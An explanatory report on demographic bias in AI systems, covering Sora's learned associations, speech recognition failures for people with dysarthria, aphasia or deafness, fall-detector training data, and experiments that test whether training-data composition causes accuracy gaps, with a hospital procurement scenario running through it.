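Video generators can cause harm through how they portray people. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's first Sora model using 3,660 clips. VEAT, the Video Embedding Association Test, adapts a method researchers already use on words and still images.

The researchers generated 30 five-second clips for each concept. An image model called CLIP converted 20 frames from each clip into lists of numbers, which they averaged. Two clips count as similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction. To test a clip of a face, the researchers took its average similarity to "pleasant" clips (from words such as "peace" and "friend") and subtracted its average similarity to "unpleasant" ones (from words such as "filth" and "murder"). If *s* is the result, the effect size for groups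 *X* and *Y* is

*d* = (mean *s* for *X* − mean *s* for *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* across both groups).

By convention, a *d* of 0.8 or more is large.

| More pleasant group | Less pleasant group | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.54 |
| European Americans | African Americans | 1.13 |
| Women | Men | 1.07 |
| European American men | African American men | 1.41 |
| African American women | European American women | 0.24 (not significant) |

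The racial difference therefore seems to come mainly from portrayals of men. But some of it could come from CLIP, which has learned its own associations from web images. If CLIP rates Black men's faces as less pleasant whatever their expression, that bias will appear in the VEAT scores as if it were Sora's. VEAT scores matched human ratings of pleasantness across ten categories of image (a correlation of 0.91), but this doesn't rule out a bias about faces. Having people who don't know the study's purpose rate the expressions in the clips would help to settle this.

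The results for jobs and awards are easier to check because people can see who appears in the videos. Across 17 occupations, the strength of Sora's association with men correlated at 0.93 with men's actual share of the workforce, and the equivalent correlation for White people was 0.83. Sora's associations therefore follow much the same order across jobs as the real workforce shares, but Sora could still exaggerate the differences. For doctors, engineers and software developers, human viewers judged that more than 27 of the 30 clips showed men, yet VEAT found only small to medium associations, apparently because work clothes distorted the measurement. A hospital that wants to check a recruitment film should count how many people from each group appear in it.

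The researchers then added instructions to avoid bias, using two versions adapted from work on language models. Both shifted the clips towards women and Black people, regardless of the original balance. This reduced the imbalance for jobs that Sora had associated with men or White people, but strengthened its existing association of nurses and primary school teachers with women. For the Nobel Peace Prize, *d* went from −0.10 to −0.23 with one version and −0.26 with the other, where negative values mean an association with women.

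The association for janitors and postal workers changed from White to Black. Sun and colleagues describe this as worsening bias, since these jobs are already stereotyped as Black. Someone who wanted equal numbers in every job might be less concerned, because the original clips leaned White. The instruction leaves unclear which outcome the user wants. Asking for a specific mix of people would be clearer, though the researchers didn't test that.

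Outsiders can't inspect Sora's training data, so the study can't separate the effect of the original videos from that of later adjustments, such as training on preference data. It also used only English prompts and didn't cover Sora 2. Comparable tests of newer generators are hard to find, as are tests of models that answer questions about video. Băltărețu and colleagues suggest applying their method to video captioning and understanding. Before letting such a model summarise footage from its wards, the hospital could show it rendered videos of the same fall with different patients and compare the answers.

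## People with disabilities in speech and video data

A tester can isolate the effect of skin tone by rendering the same fall with different skin tones, but can rarely isolate the effect of a disability as cleanly. A stroke, for example, can change how someone speaks, walks and falls. Disability is also harder to cover in a dataset than most other attributes.

### Why disability is hard to cover

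Speech and language disabilities are hard to represent in a dataset partly because they vary so much. Dysarthria, caused by damage to the nerves and muscles that control speech, can blur consonants, distort vowels, make the voice nasal or change its speed. Different types of dysarthria distort speech in different ways, according to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025). Aphasia affects language itself, so a person may pronounce words clearly but struggle to find them. People who stutter repeat or stretch sounds, or get stuck before them. A dataset that covers one of these conditions well may be little help with the others. Two people with the same diagnosis can also sound very different, and one person's speech may be clear in the morning and slurred by evening.

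Some conditions are also rare. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, put the share of people with aphasia at 0.06%. A random sample of 10,000 speakers would include about six people with aphasia.

Quality filters can then remove the few recordings that exist. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition* notes that earlier studies often found WERs above 30% for moderate dysarthria and above 60% for severe dysarthria. A filter set at 30%, like the Alibaba team's, would probably discard much of the moderately impaired speech and nearly all of the severely impaired speech. The developers wouldn't notice this loss without labels for disability.

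Those labels are health data, so the law limits who may hold them. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that unusual patterns in the data make disabled people easier to re-identify. Someone could also take recordings that were collected to make systems fairer, use them to build software that detects disabilities, and then discriminate against people who have them.

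Finally, recording can be tiring. People whose breath or muscles give out quickly may be unable to read aloud for an hour, so projects that require long sessions will tend to recruit people with milder impairments.

### Datasets made with disabled people

Kamikubo and colleagues reviewed 190 accessibility datasets, which contain data from disabled people or older adults. The datasets date from 1984 to 2021 and include voice recordings, videos of signing, photographs taken by blind people and records of movement. Anyone could download 84 of them, and 41 more were available on request. The researchers found no sign that the owners of the other 65 intended to share them.

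Documentation was as patchy as it is for general speech datasets:

| Information about contributors | Datasets that report it |
|---|---|
| Gender | 103 (54%) |
| Age | 89 (47%) |
| Education | 23 (12%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 9 (5%) |
| None of these | 71 (37%) |

Age coverage was fairly good in the 89 datasets that reported age. Almost half included at least one person aged 65 or over, although only 7% included anyone aged 85 or over. A single person is enough for a dataset to be counted, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a dataset covers the hospital's oldest patients. Older people were scarce in datasets about autism, developmental disabilities and learning disabilities. Most datasets are also small, and those that reported age had an average of 67 disabled or older contributors.

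Men and boys made up 60% of contributors in the average dataset that reported gender. The imbalance was greatest in datasets about developmental disabilities, where women and girls made up 28%, and autism, where they made up 33%. Doctors diagnose autism less often in girls, partly because the diagnostic criteria can miss how it appears in them, so recruiting through clinics can leave girls underrepresented in a dataset. In datasets about vision, the sexes were about equally represented.

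Little is known about the race of participants in these datasets. Of the nine datasets that reported it, eight came from institutions in the United States and one from Britain, and some gave only the share of participants who were White. One listed every participant's race as "1" without explaining the code. A developer who adds such data to improve coverage of disability can't tell whether it includes disabled people of every race.

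### Dysarthria and the Speech Accessibility Project

Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, report that the largest suitable public collection of dysarthric speech in English between 2008 and 2023 had only 22 hours of recordings from 16 people. Over that period, the lowest error rates of speech recognisers fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and by a factor of five for other speech, so the ratio of the dysarthric error rate to the other grew by about two-thirds.

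The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, is collecting a much larger dataset. The part used for a 2025 contest has about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a form of motor neurone disease) or a past stroke. They recorded themselves at home on their own devices.

People with Parkinson's supplied 73% of the training speech because the project recruited only them for most of the recording period. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) reports that speech therapists gave most of the contest recordings the mildest of seven ratings for intelligibility. The dataset greatly improves coverage, but it still contains little severe dysarthria.

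Twenty-two teams submitted recognisers, which the organisers tested on new speakers and on sentences absent from the training data. The baseline, Whisper-large-v2 without adaptation, had a WER of 17.8%. The newer Whisper-large-v3 did worse, at 22.8%. The winning team fine-tuned an Nvidia recogniser on the project's data and reached 8.1%.

The results for individual speakers varied widely. The table gives the average WER per speaker, with the standard deviation between speakers in brackets:

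| | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 18.5% (19.3 points) | 9.6% (14.0 points) |
| ALS | 16.3% (10.3 points) | 5.1% (3.3 points) |

For speakers with Parkinson's disease, the winner's error rate has a standard deviation larger than its average. Error rates can't go below zero, so the recogniser served most of these people well and a few very badly. The final test had 50 speakers, and it included too few people with strokes, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome for Zheng and colleagues to analyse those groups separately. The hospital's dysarthric patients have mostly had strokes, so the contest is weak evidence about them.

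The scoring rules also make the recognisers look slightly better than they are. The organisers compared each transcript with two correct versions, one with stutters and self-corrections and one without, and kept the lower error rate. They also capped the WER of each recording at 100%. If a patient says five words and the recogniser returns them correctly but adds 20 invented ones, the usual WER is 400%. The cap reduces this to 100%, the same score as a blank transcript, even though a blank transcript would be much safer for a doctor to use.

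The contest also scored transcripts for meaning, and this score sometimes ranked them differently from WER. When one person asked "how do you spell exercise", one recogniser produced "how do you feel exercise", which had a WER of 20% and a meaning score of 42%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which had a WER of 40% and a meaning score of 90%.

### Pauses, stutters and aphasia

Voice assistants commonly detect that someone has finished speaking by waiting for a silence of a certain length. If the limit is one second and a patient with aphasia needs three to find a word, the system cuts the patient off. Lin and colleagues note that such limits suit typical adult conversation, and that voice assistants can be unusable for people who stutter. A longer limit would help but would slow replies for everyone else, so letting each user set it may be the best design.

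Transcription services can also cut speakers off when they pause. Mei and colleagues compared six commercial services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 people without it. Microsoft's default setting stopped transcribing at long pauses, so they switched to one that continued. Their published error rate for Microsoft therefore excludes this failure, which a buyer who kept the default setting would encounter. If a patient says 27 words and the transcript stops after nine, the word error rate is at least two-thirds, even if those nine words are correct.

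All six services did worse for people with aphasia, by 6 to 10 points. The gap remained when the researchers compared recordings matched on the speaker's age, gender, ethnicity and education, the background noise and the number of words. A study of one recogniser built for aphasic speech, *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), found larger gaps:

| | With aphasia | Without aphasia |
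|---|---|---|
| Rev AI, best of the six services | 12% | 6% |
| Microsoft, worst of the six services | 17% | 9% |
| Whisper-large-v3, in the 2024 study | 38.4% | 25.0% |
| The study's own recogniser | 24.5% | 12.0% |

The upper and lower halves of the table come from different recordings, so they aren't comparable. Within the 2024 study, the new recogniser cut errors by about 13 points for both groups, leaving the gap almost unchanged. Error rates were also higher for speakers with more severe aphasia. The six services date from October 2023, but newer results still show many errors. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark of four recognisers in which the best had a median WER of about 21%. All four tended to leave out verbs. A note that omits "stopped" from "stopped the tablets" could mislead a doctor more than the error rate suggests.

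Dementia causes similar difficulties, which matters for a hospital with many patients over 75. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) tested three speech recognisers on German speech. All three made more errors for people with mild cognitive impairment than for healthy people, and the most for people with dementia.

Testers must also decide what counts as a correct transcript. Suppose a patient who stutters says "I I want the um the blue cup" and the recogniser outputs "I want the blue cup". If the reference transcript includes every sound, the recogniser has missed three of eight words, a WER of 37.5%. If the reference leaves out repetitions and fillers, the WER is zero. A speech therapist may need the repetitions and fillers, while most patients would probably prefer to leave them out of a letter to their doctor. Mei and colleagues recommend asking the speakers and reporting results for several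 kinds of transcript.

### Invented text

Recognisers can also fill a pause with words that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023 on 13,140 short clips from interviews with people with and without aphasia. Invented text often changed between runs, so they transcribed the clips twice and looked for transcripts that differed and were longer than what the person had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The method would miss invented text that was the same both times, so the true rate may have been higher.

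The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they described violence, contained made-up facts about people or sounded like an authority such as a broadcaster. In one clip, a man described his wife making a doctor's appointment, and Whisper added an exchange about someone's "handicap". In a medical record, a sentence like that could be mistaken for something the patient had said.

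Invented text was more common in the aphasia group, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and Koenecke and colleagues linked it to the longer silences in those speakers' recordings. Clips from people with aphasia were also about twice as long on average (15.5 seconds compared with 7.8), so length alone could explain part of the difference in how many clips contained invented text.

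These results describe a service from 2023, and developers have since worked on the problem. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) presents a modified Whisper that invented no harmful text on the recordings the earlier team had identified, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. The original Whisper family still has the fault. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper-large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) also found that Whisper invents sentences when there is no speech, and warns that developers train other speech recognisers on its transcripts, which could pass the fault on.

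A recording with no speech is an extreme case, so the 40.3% cannot be used to estimate how often a current recogniser adds words that patients with aphasia did not say. The hospital could measure that directly by marking the silences in its test recordings and counting the words the recogniser places in them.

### Deaf speech and a disputed job interview

Deaf people's speech can differ from hearing people's in ways that speech recognisers handle badly. Research by Robin Zhao and colleagues, cited in the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), found that several recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, ten times the usual error rate. Error rates probably vary widely among these speakers, since someone who lost their hearing at 70 may sound much as they did before.

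The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed the complaint in March 2025 for a deaf Pawnee woman it calls D.K. She had worked for the software company Intuit for several tax seasons and received bonuses every year. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit required a recorded video interview on HireVue's platform.

According to the complaint, D.K. asked for captions typed by a person for the interview, and Intuit told her that the platform had subtitles. She found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes. The ACLU also alleges that HireVue's software probably transcribed her answers badly and scored her lower as a result. Intuit rejected her, and she later received feedback advising her to be more concise and to "practice active listening".

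The complaint also describes an earlier problem with software that Intuit used to check whether staff followed a script on customer calls. The software marked D.K. down because it misrecognized her speech, and Intuit responded by moving her from phone calls to written chat.

Both companies told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the complaint was without merit. HireVue's chief executive said Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment, and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, errors in an automatic transcript can't have lowered D.K.'s score, but the allegation about captions would remain because it doesn't depend on scoring. The companies' records of the interview could show whether Intuit used an AI-based assessment, but they aren't public.

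The complaint went to Colorado's civil rights agency and its federal counterpart, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and no decision appears to be public. Bussing, in *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* (2026), wrote that outsiders could see little of its progress because an agency was handling it. *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a page by Public Justice, which also represents D.K., lists no outcome. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC told its offices to close, by 30 September 2025, investigations into neutral practices that harm one group more than others. D.K.'s complaint also alleges a refused accommodation, so the instruction did not necessarily end it.

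The ACLU (2026) has since asked California to investigate another vendor, Criteria Corporation. The complaint mainly concerns a test in which applicants interpret facial expressions, which the ACLU says resembles a clinical test for autism. It also raises concerns about AI video interviews.

### Recognisers adapted to one person

When a general recogniser fails, a developer can adapt it to one speaker. The user records phrases whose wording the system already has, and further training adjusts the recogniser until its transcripts match. Adjusting the whole model on a few hundred phrases could make it memorise them, so developers often freeze the model and train a small addition. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a frozen table of numbers *W* becomes

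*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 1,280 rows and columns, it holds about 1.6 million numbers. With *B* 8 columns wide and *A* 8 rows high, training adjusts only 20,480 numbers, or 1.25% as many. The provider can then store a small file for each user instead of a whole recogniser.

Several leading teams in the 2025 contest used versions of this method to adapt to dysarthric speech in general. One team also gave its recogniser a numerical summary of each speaker's voice, and ranked fourth on the score for meaning. That team also fine-tuned on the project's data, so its result doesn't show how much personalisation alone helped.

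Personalisation moves some of the work from the developer to the user. If a system needs 500 phrases and a user takes 15 seconds to record each one, the recording takes more than two hours without breaks, and the user may find speech exhausting. People with aphasia may be unable to read the prompts. If the user's condition gets worse over time, as ALS does, the recordings go out of date and the user has to make more. The user must also trust the provider with a large sample of a recognisable voice.

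Spending hours personalising a recogniser may be worthwhile for someone who dictates every day, but it is of little use to a patient who had a stroke yesterday and sees a doctor this morning. A hospital therefore needs a recogniser that works reasonably well for dysarthric speakers it was not trained on, and could offer personalisation to patients who come back often.

### Sign language

Deaf patients who sign can use a speech recogniser only through an interpreter. The transcript then records the interpreter's words, so a low error rate shows that the system transcribed the interpreter accurately. Any interpreting mistake goes into the notes unmarked.

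The datasets used to train systems that recognise signing from video have their own population bias. RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather 2014T, a widely used dataset, has nine signers, all interpreters for weather forecasts on German television. How2Sign, a dataset of American Sign Language, has 11 signers, of whom four are deaf, two are hard of hearing and five are hearing. An interpreter working live from speech may follow the order of the spoken words and sign differently from deaf people talking among themselves. A system trained on interpreters could therefore fail for deaf people.

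Larger collections often come from the web, where less is known about the signers. Kamikubo and colleagues found that most datasets in their hearing category gave no ages, and the average age in the rest was about 28. The makers of some YouTube collections guessed signers' gender from their appearance. Records are better when signers are deliberately recruited. One corpus in the review has 249 signers, 52% of them women, and its makers chose four age bands to reflect how deaf people of different generations had learned to sign. A hospital would still need to check whether the corpus includes signers with arthritis or an arm weakened by a stroke, whose signing may have changed as much as a dysarthric speaker's voice.

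### Wheelchairs, walking frames and canes

Adding training examples of a group doesn't always fix a model's errors with that group. Kamikubo and colleagues describe a simulation by Jutta Treviranus, a researcher on inclusive design, in which models for self-driving cars ran over a person pushing themselves backwards in a wheelchair. After Treviranus added training examples of people in wheelchairs, the models made the same mistake with more confidence. Treviranus suspected that moving backwards was still too unusual. If nearly all the new examples showed people rolling forwards, the models may have learned more firmly that wheelchairs go the way they face. This is only one case, but it shows why a dataset has to include the different ways wheelchair users move, and why counting them isn't enough to establish coverage.

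Some data on mobility aids comes from hospitals. Researchers in Freiburg made the Mobility Aids dataset for a hospital robot. It has over 17,000 images, with labels for people walking unaided, sitting in a wheelchair, pushing someone else's wheelchair, using crutches or using a walking frame. It has no separate category for canes.

If a ward camera covers a width of 10 metres and the software shrinks each frame to 640 pixels across, a cane 2 centimetres thick is about one pixel wide and can be almost undetectable. A fall detector must still track a person who leans on a cane, stops often and turns in small steps, though it may not need to detect the cane itself.

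If a vendor's detector finds all ten wheelchair users in a test, that is weak evidence that it is reliable, because a detector that misses 26% of wheelchair users would still find all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

### Acted falls and real ones

Fall detectors depend heavily on data from people acting out falls. UP-Fall, a public dataset with video and wearable sensor readings, contains recordings of 17 healthy people aged 18 to 24, each performing five kinds of fall. Asking frail people to fall would be dangerous, but using young, healthy volunteers leaves out almost everyone hospitals want to protect.

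Real falls look different from acted ones. In 2013, Stephen Robinovitch and colleagues published an analysis of 227 falls recorded on video in two Canadian care homes. The most common cause was a badly judged shift of weight (41%). Trips and stumbles caused 21%, and slips only 3%. An actor who expects to land on a mat also has no reason to grab at a bed rail or pull a walking frame down with them.

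A fall detector that has learned to identify falls by a rapid drop from standing could miss a patient who slides slowly off a bed, or a wheelchair user who tips forward from a height of half a metre. Someone who can't lower themselves gently may also drop into a chair every time they sit, and the detector could raise a false alarm each time.

The hospital should ask how many real falls the vendor tested the detector on, how old the people who fell were, and what mobility aids they used. It could also trial the detector on its wards while nurses follow their usual routine, and compare the alarms with the falls that staff record. Finding falls that nobody saw would require a separate check of the video.

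Suppose the trial's cameras cover 200 patients, who have five falls per 1,000 patient-days, or one fall a day. The hospital would need about six and a half months to record 196 falls, the number needed in each group according to the earlier calculation. If wheelchair users have a tenth of the falls, recording 196 of theirs would take more than five years, so several hospitals would have to pool their results.

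## Testing whether the data caused the gap

Suppose the hospital finds that a recogniser gets far more words wrong for patients with dysarthria, and the vendor admits that its training data includes few such people. These two facts don't establish that the shortage caused the errors. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, draws that kind of conclusion about group gaps in general, and calls the composition of the training data their primary cause. Recording more patients should help if that is right, but if something else is to blame, the vendor could spend a year recording them and change little.

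The higher error rate for Black speakers in Fair-Speech remained when Herron and colleagues compared similar people. The mix of people in the test is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the training data, the recordings or the design of the recognisers still could.

### Ways a gap can arise

The first five causes in this table come from the data that developers use to build a system. The last three are rival explanations.

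| Possible cause | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Training data has few dysarthric speakers | Swap some other speakers for dysarthric ones |
| Shortcut | Only young actors fall in the training clips, so the detector links falls with youth | Add older people falling and young people lying down |
| Filtering | A quality filter discards slurred speech | Retrain without the filter |
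| Biased labels | Transcribers "correct" dialect grammar | Have other people transcribe the same recordings |
| Preference data | Most judges like brisk speech | Change the judgements and keep the recordings |
| Noise | One group's test recordings come from a busier room | Record everyone in the same room |
| Harder signal | Dark skin returns a weaker pulse signal to the camera | Train on equal data and see whether a gap remains |
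| Model design | The system stops listening after a one-second pause | Change the limit and keep the data |

These causes can combine. Slurred speech may be harder to recognise than clear speech even for a recogniser trained on equal amounts of both. If so, a shortage of slurred speech in the training data does more damage than it otherwise would. Developers can also make a data problem worse by using a benchmark that leaves out the affected group to choose between versions of a system.

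To isolate the effect of the data, a researcher has to train the system at least twice, changing only the makeup of the training data. Both versions need the same design, training procedure and total amount of data. The amount has to match because adding 100 hours of dysarthric speech also makes the dataset larger, which might improve results for everyone. The researcher then tests both versions on the same recordings, so the microphones, rooms and voices in the test can't by themselves explain a change in the gap.

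Two models trained on different datasets can also perform differently by chance, because a neural network starts from random values and the results depend on which individuals were picked for each dataset. The researcher should therefore repeat the training with different starting values and different people. These experiments are expensive, and a hospital that buys a finished product can't retrain it, so most evidence about real systems is weaker than what these experiments provide.

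### Women in French broadcasts

Research on French radio and television illustrates how hard it is to test whether the data caused the gap. *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2019) examined a speech recogniser trained on about 100 hours of broadcasts, mostly news. Women were 33% of the speakers in the training data and had 23% of the speaking time. On another 70 hours of broadcasts, the recogniser's average word error rate was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men.

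If the shortage of women's speech were the whole explanation, women should fare worse in every kind of programme. The median error rates show otherwise:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared speech | 18% | 21% |
| Spontaneous speech | 61% | 37% |
| Frequent speakers, such as presenters | 21% | 21% |
| Occasional speakers, such as guests | 39% | 29% |

Only the gaps for spontaneous speech and occasional speakers were statistically significant. The direction of the gap also varied from show to show. The researchers cite earlier work on broadcasts and phone calls that found fewer errors for women.

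Their suggested explanation is that the recogniser adjusted itself to each person using that person's speech in the programme, and presenters supplied plenty of speech for this while guests supplied very little. If the unadjusted recogniser works better for men because it learned mostly from men, the adjustment could close the gap for female presenters but leave it open for female guests. This is plausible, and would make the shortage of women's speech in the training data part of the cause. But the female guests may also have been on livelier or noisier shows than the men. With only one training dataset, the study can't separate these possibilities.

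### Changing the mix of men and women

Two years later the same researchers ran the missing experiment, on English audiobooks from LibriSpeech. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, trained a recogniser from scratch on several mixes of male and female readers. They tested each version on the same 87 books, read by 40 other people:

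| Training books read by women | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 points |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 2.6 points |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 points |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 points |
| All | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 points |

The three mixed datasets had 3,816 books each. The two single-gender ones had 2,671, so their error rates aren't fully comparable with the others, but they are comparable with each other. They allow a rough division of the gap into two parts. Let *c* be the part that stays the same whatever the training data, and *e* the part that depends on which gender the recogniser learned from. Then

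men only: *c* + *e* = 5.6

women only: *c* − *e* = −1.8,

which gives *c* = 1.9 and *e* = 3.7. On this reading, leaving out a gender entirely costs it 3.7 points relative to the other one, and women do 1.9 points worse for some other reason. A balanced dataset should then leave a gap of 1.9 points, which is what the balanced dataset in the table produced. Two more balanced datasets had gaps of 2.1 and 1.5.

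The data caused part of the gap in this recogniser. The remaining 1.9 points might arise because this design handles women's voices less well, or because of which 40 people were in the test, some of whom may have had poor microphones. The researchers' significance tests don't help much in choosing between these explanations, because they count each book as independent evidence even when one person read several.

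Within the range of 30% to 70% women, the proportion of women affected the WER less than the choice of individual speakers did. The three mixed datasets had overall WERs of 9.7%, 10.2% and 9.0%, which did not differ significantly. The two extra balanced datasets differed only in their readers, yet their WERs of 9.3% and 7.7% differed significantly. Changing only the network's starting values made no significant difference. A vendor that compares one balanced dataset with one unbalanced dataset could therefore mistake a lucky draw of speakers for the benefit of balance.

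### Fine-tuning a recogniser that already knows both

ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ran a similar experiment on a recogniser that had already learned from a huge amount of speech. They fine-tuned the small version of Whisper on 11 mixes of LibriSpeech readers, from no women to all women in steps of ten percentage points. Every mix had 2,671 audio files. Some of the results were as follows, with a positive gap meaning more errors for women:

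| Fine-tuning files read by women | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper before fine-tuning | 11.7% | 9.1% | 2.6 points |
| None | 8.5% | 8.4% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 8.2% | 9.6% | −1.5 points |
| 40% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 8.5% | 8.9% | −0.4 points |
| 70% | 7.5% | 7.7% | −0.2 points |
| 80% | 9.6% | 10.2% | −0.6 points |
| 100% | 7.6% | 9.5% | −1.9 points |

The mix with no women produced the smallest gap. The paper concludes that the relationship between mix and error is complex, and that 60–70% women offers the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

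Chance is a simpler explanation for most of the pattern. When the share of women rose from 70% to 80%, errors rose by more than two points for both women and men, which is hard to attribute to gender. Across all 11 mixes, the gap moves in women's favour by about 0.8 points between the lowest and highest shares of women. But the correlation is only −0.36, and with 11 results it would have to reach about −0.60 to be statistically significant.

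The test set had 17 women and 16 men. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a test that small can reliably detect a gap only if it is at least about one standard deviation of individual speakers' error rates. If that standard deviation is 5 points, every gap in the table is too small to detect reliably. Comparing two versions of a recogniser on the same 33 people would be more precise, because the voices are the same in both tests, but the paper reports no results by speaker, repeated runs or significance tests. The paper therefore doesn't justify recommending 70% women or saying that an all-male dataset is fair.

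ElGhazaly and colleagues looked for other explanations. The books' difficulty and similarity to the test material hardly varied between mixes, but the pitch of the voices did, and the researchers suggest that a wider range of pitch reduces errors. The all-male mix counts against this, since it had the fewest high voices, yet the WER for women was slightly below women's average WER across the 11 mixes.

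Comparing Whisper with the recogniser trained from scratch is more informative than comparing the mixes. When its training data included no women, the recogniser trained from scratch got 14.7% of women's words wrong. Whisper got fewer of women's words wrong after fine-tuning on men alone than it had before. Its original 680,000 hours of training audio presumably included many women, so roughly 470 hours of male readers could adapt it to the style of audiobooks without making it worse at recognising women's speech. The fine-tuning experiment tests only the data used in that late stage of training, so it can't show whether the original data caused the 2.6-point gap Whisper had before fine-tuning. For the same reason, a vendor that fine-tunes someone else's model can't rule out a data problem by describing its own recordings.

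### More speakers or more accents

If the choice of individuals matters so much, having more of them might help. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, tested this by holding the total hours of training speech fixed and dividing them among more people. All the training speakers of a language had one accent (American English, Mexican Spanish or the Mandarin of Anhui province), and the test speakers had others. The scores are character error rates, which count wrong characters instead of wrong words:

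| Speakers | English, 5 hours in total | Spanish, 5 hours in total | Mandarin, 2.5 hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3% | 7.8% | 60.3% |
| 10 | 15.9% | 7.5% | 51.6% |
| 15 | 15.7% | 7.2% | 39.9% |

Errors fell in all three languages, though only slightly in Spanish. The researchers trained each version three times, and the drops for English and Mandarin are well outside the variation they report between runs. In a separate test, they trained on up to 40 hours of recordings from a single American speaker. As the hours increased, errors on American speech kept falling, but errors on non-native accents stayed at around 20%.

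This supports the "too few examples" explanation if "examples" means speakers rather than hours of speech. A recogniser trained on 40 hours of one person's speech can't learn to separate features of the language from features of that person's voice.

Surprisingly, adding accents barely helped. The researchers kept the number of speakers and hours the same but replaced up to four speakers with people who had other accents. In English and Spanish, errors on unseen accents fell at first and then rose, and in Mandarin there was no benefit.

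That result doesn't show that accents are unimportant in training data. Each new accent had only one speaker, so a recogniser was unlikely to separate the accent from that person's voice. The accents added to the English data (Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand) were all native, while the test speakers were non-native, with first languages such as Hindi, Korean and Arabic. Training on an Irish speaker may do little to help a recogniser transcribe a Korean one. The English test also had only six speakers, one per accent.

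Apart from the single-speaker test, the experiments used at most 20 hours of speech, and none used more than 25 speakers. All of them fine-tuned a model already trained on speech in many languages. The results apply best to building a recogniser for a language with few recordings. For a commercial system trained on thousands of speakers, another hundred similar voices may add nothing, and a missing accent may be the main problem.

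### Voices that stay hard to recognise

Recognisers may make more errors for some groups whatever the training data contains. In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside recognisers, using the Sonos recordings. A recogniser's encoder turns each moment of sound into a list of numbers. The researchers kept the encoders fixed and trained a simple classifier to identify speech sounds, such as "t" or "ee", from those lists.

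The classifier can fail for a group in two ways. If children's "ee" sounds consistently produce different numbers from adults', a classifier trained on adults will be tuned to the wrong numbers, and training it on children will fix the problem. If the numbers for children's "ee" sounds have about the same average as adults' but vary more, they will overlap with those for other sounds, and choosing different speakers to train the classifier will help much less.

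To tell these apart, the researchers trained classifiers on one group at a time and on balanced groups, always with the same number of speakers. Training on a group's own speakers sometimes improved its results, so the first kind of error exists. But the same groups nearly always had the best or worst results, whichever group the classifier was trained on. The groups with the worst results also had the most scattered sounds. The researchers conclude that scatter is probably the bigger obstacle to equal accuracy.

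This is evidence that the final stage of training is not the only cause of the gap, but the encoder's own training data could still be a cause. The encoder may scatter children's sounds because few children were in that data. The paper also cites a finding that encoders trained only on languages other than English show the same biases as those trained on English, which suggests that some voices are inherently harder to model. But datasets in different languages can share gaps, and most of them leave out children. Training one encoder on speech from many children and another on speech from none would be a much better test.

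### Web images and learned associations

Retraining is hardest with the largest models, so researchers often compare a model's behaviour with statistics from its data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* does this for a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the researchers took the images that had the word in their caption and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how strongly versions of CLIP, an image model trained on the same collection, associated each word with women or men.

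The two measures had correlations of 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which photographs the researchers used to represent women and men. The square of the correlation, *R*², is the share of the variation between words that a straight line accounts for, and here it was 57% to 71%. Two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion gave similar results. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each word, and the share of women in the captioned images accounted for 63–64% of the variation in the share of women in the generated pictures.

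These strong relationships fit the idea that a model learns from which words and people appear together, as well as from how many people of each group there are. In this collection, for example, people who look Middle Eastern appear about three times as often when the caption includes a word about crime as they do overall.

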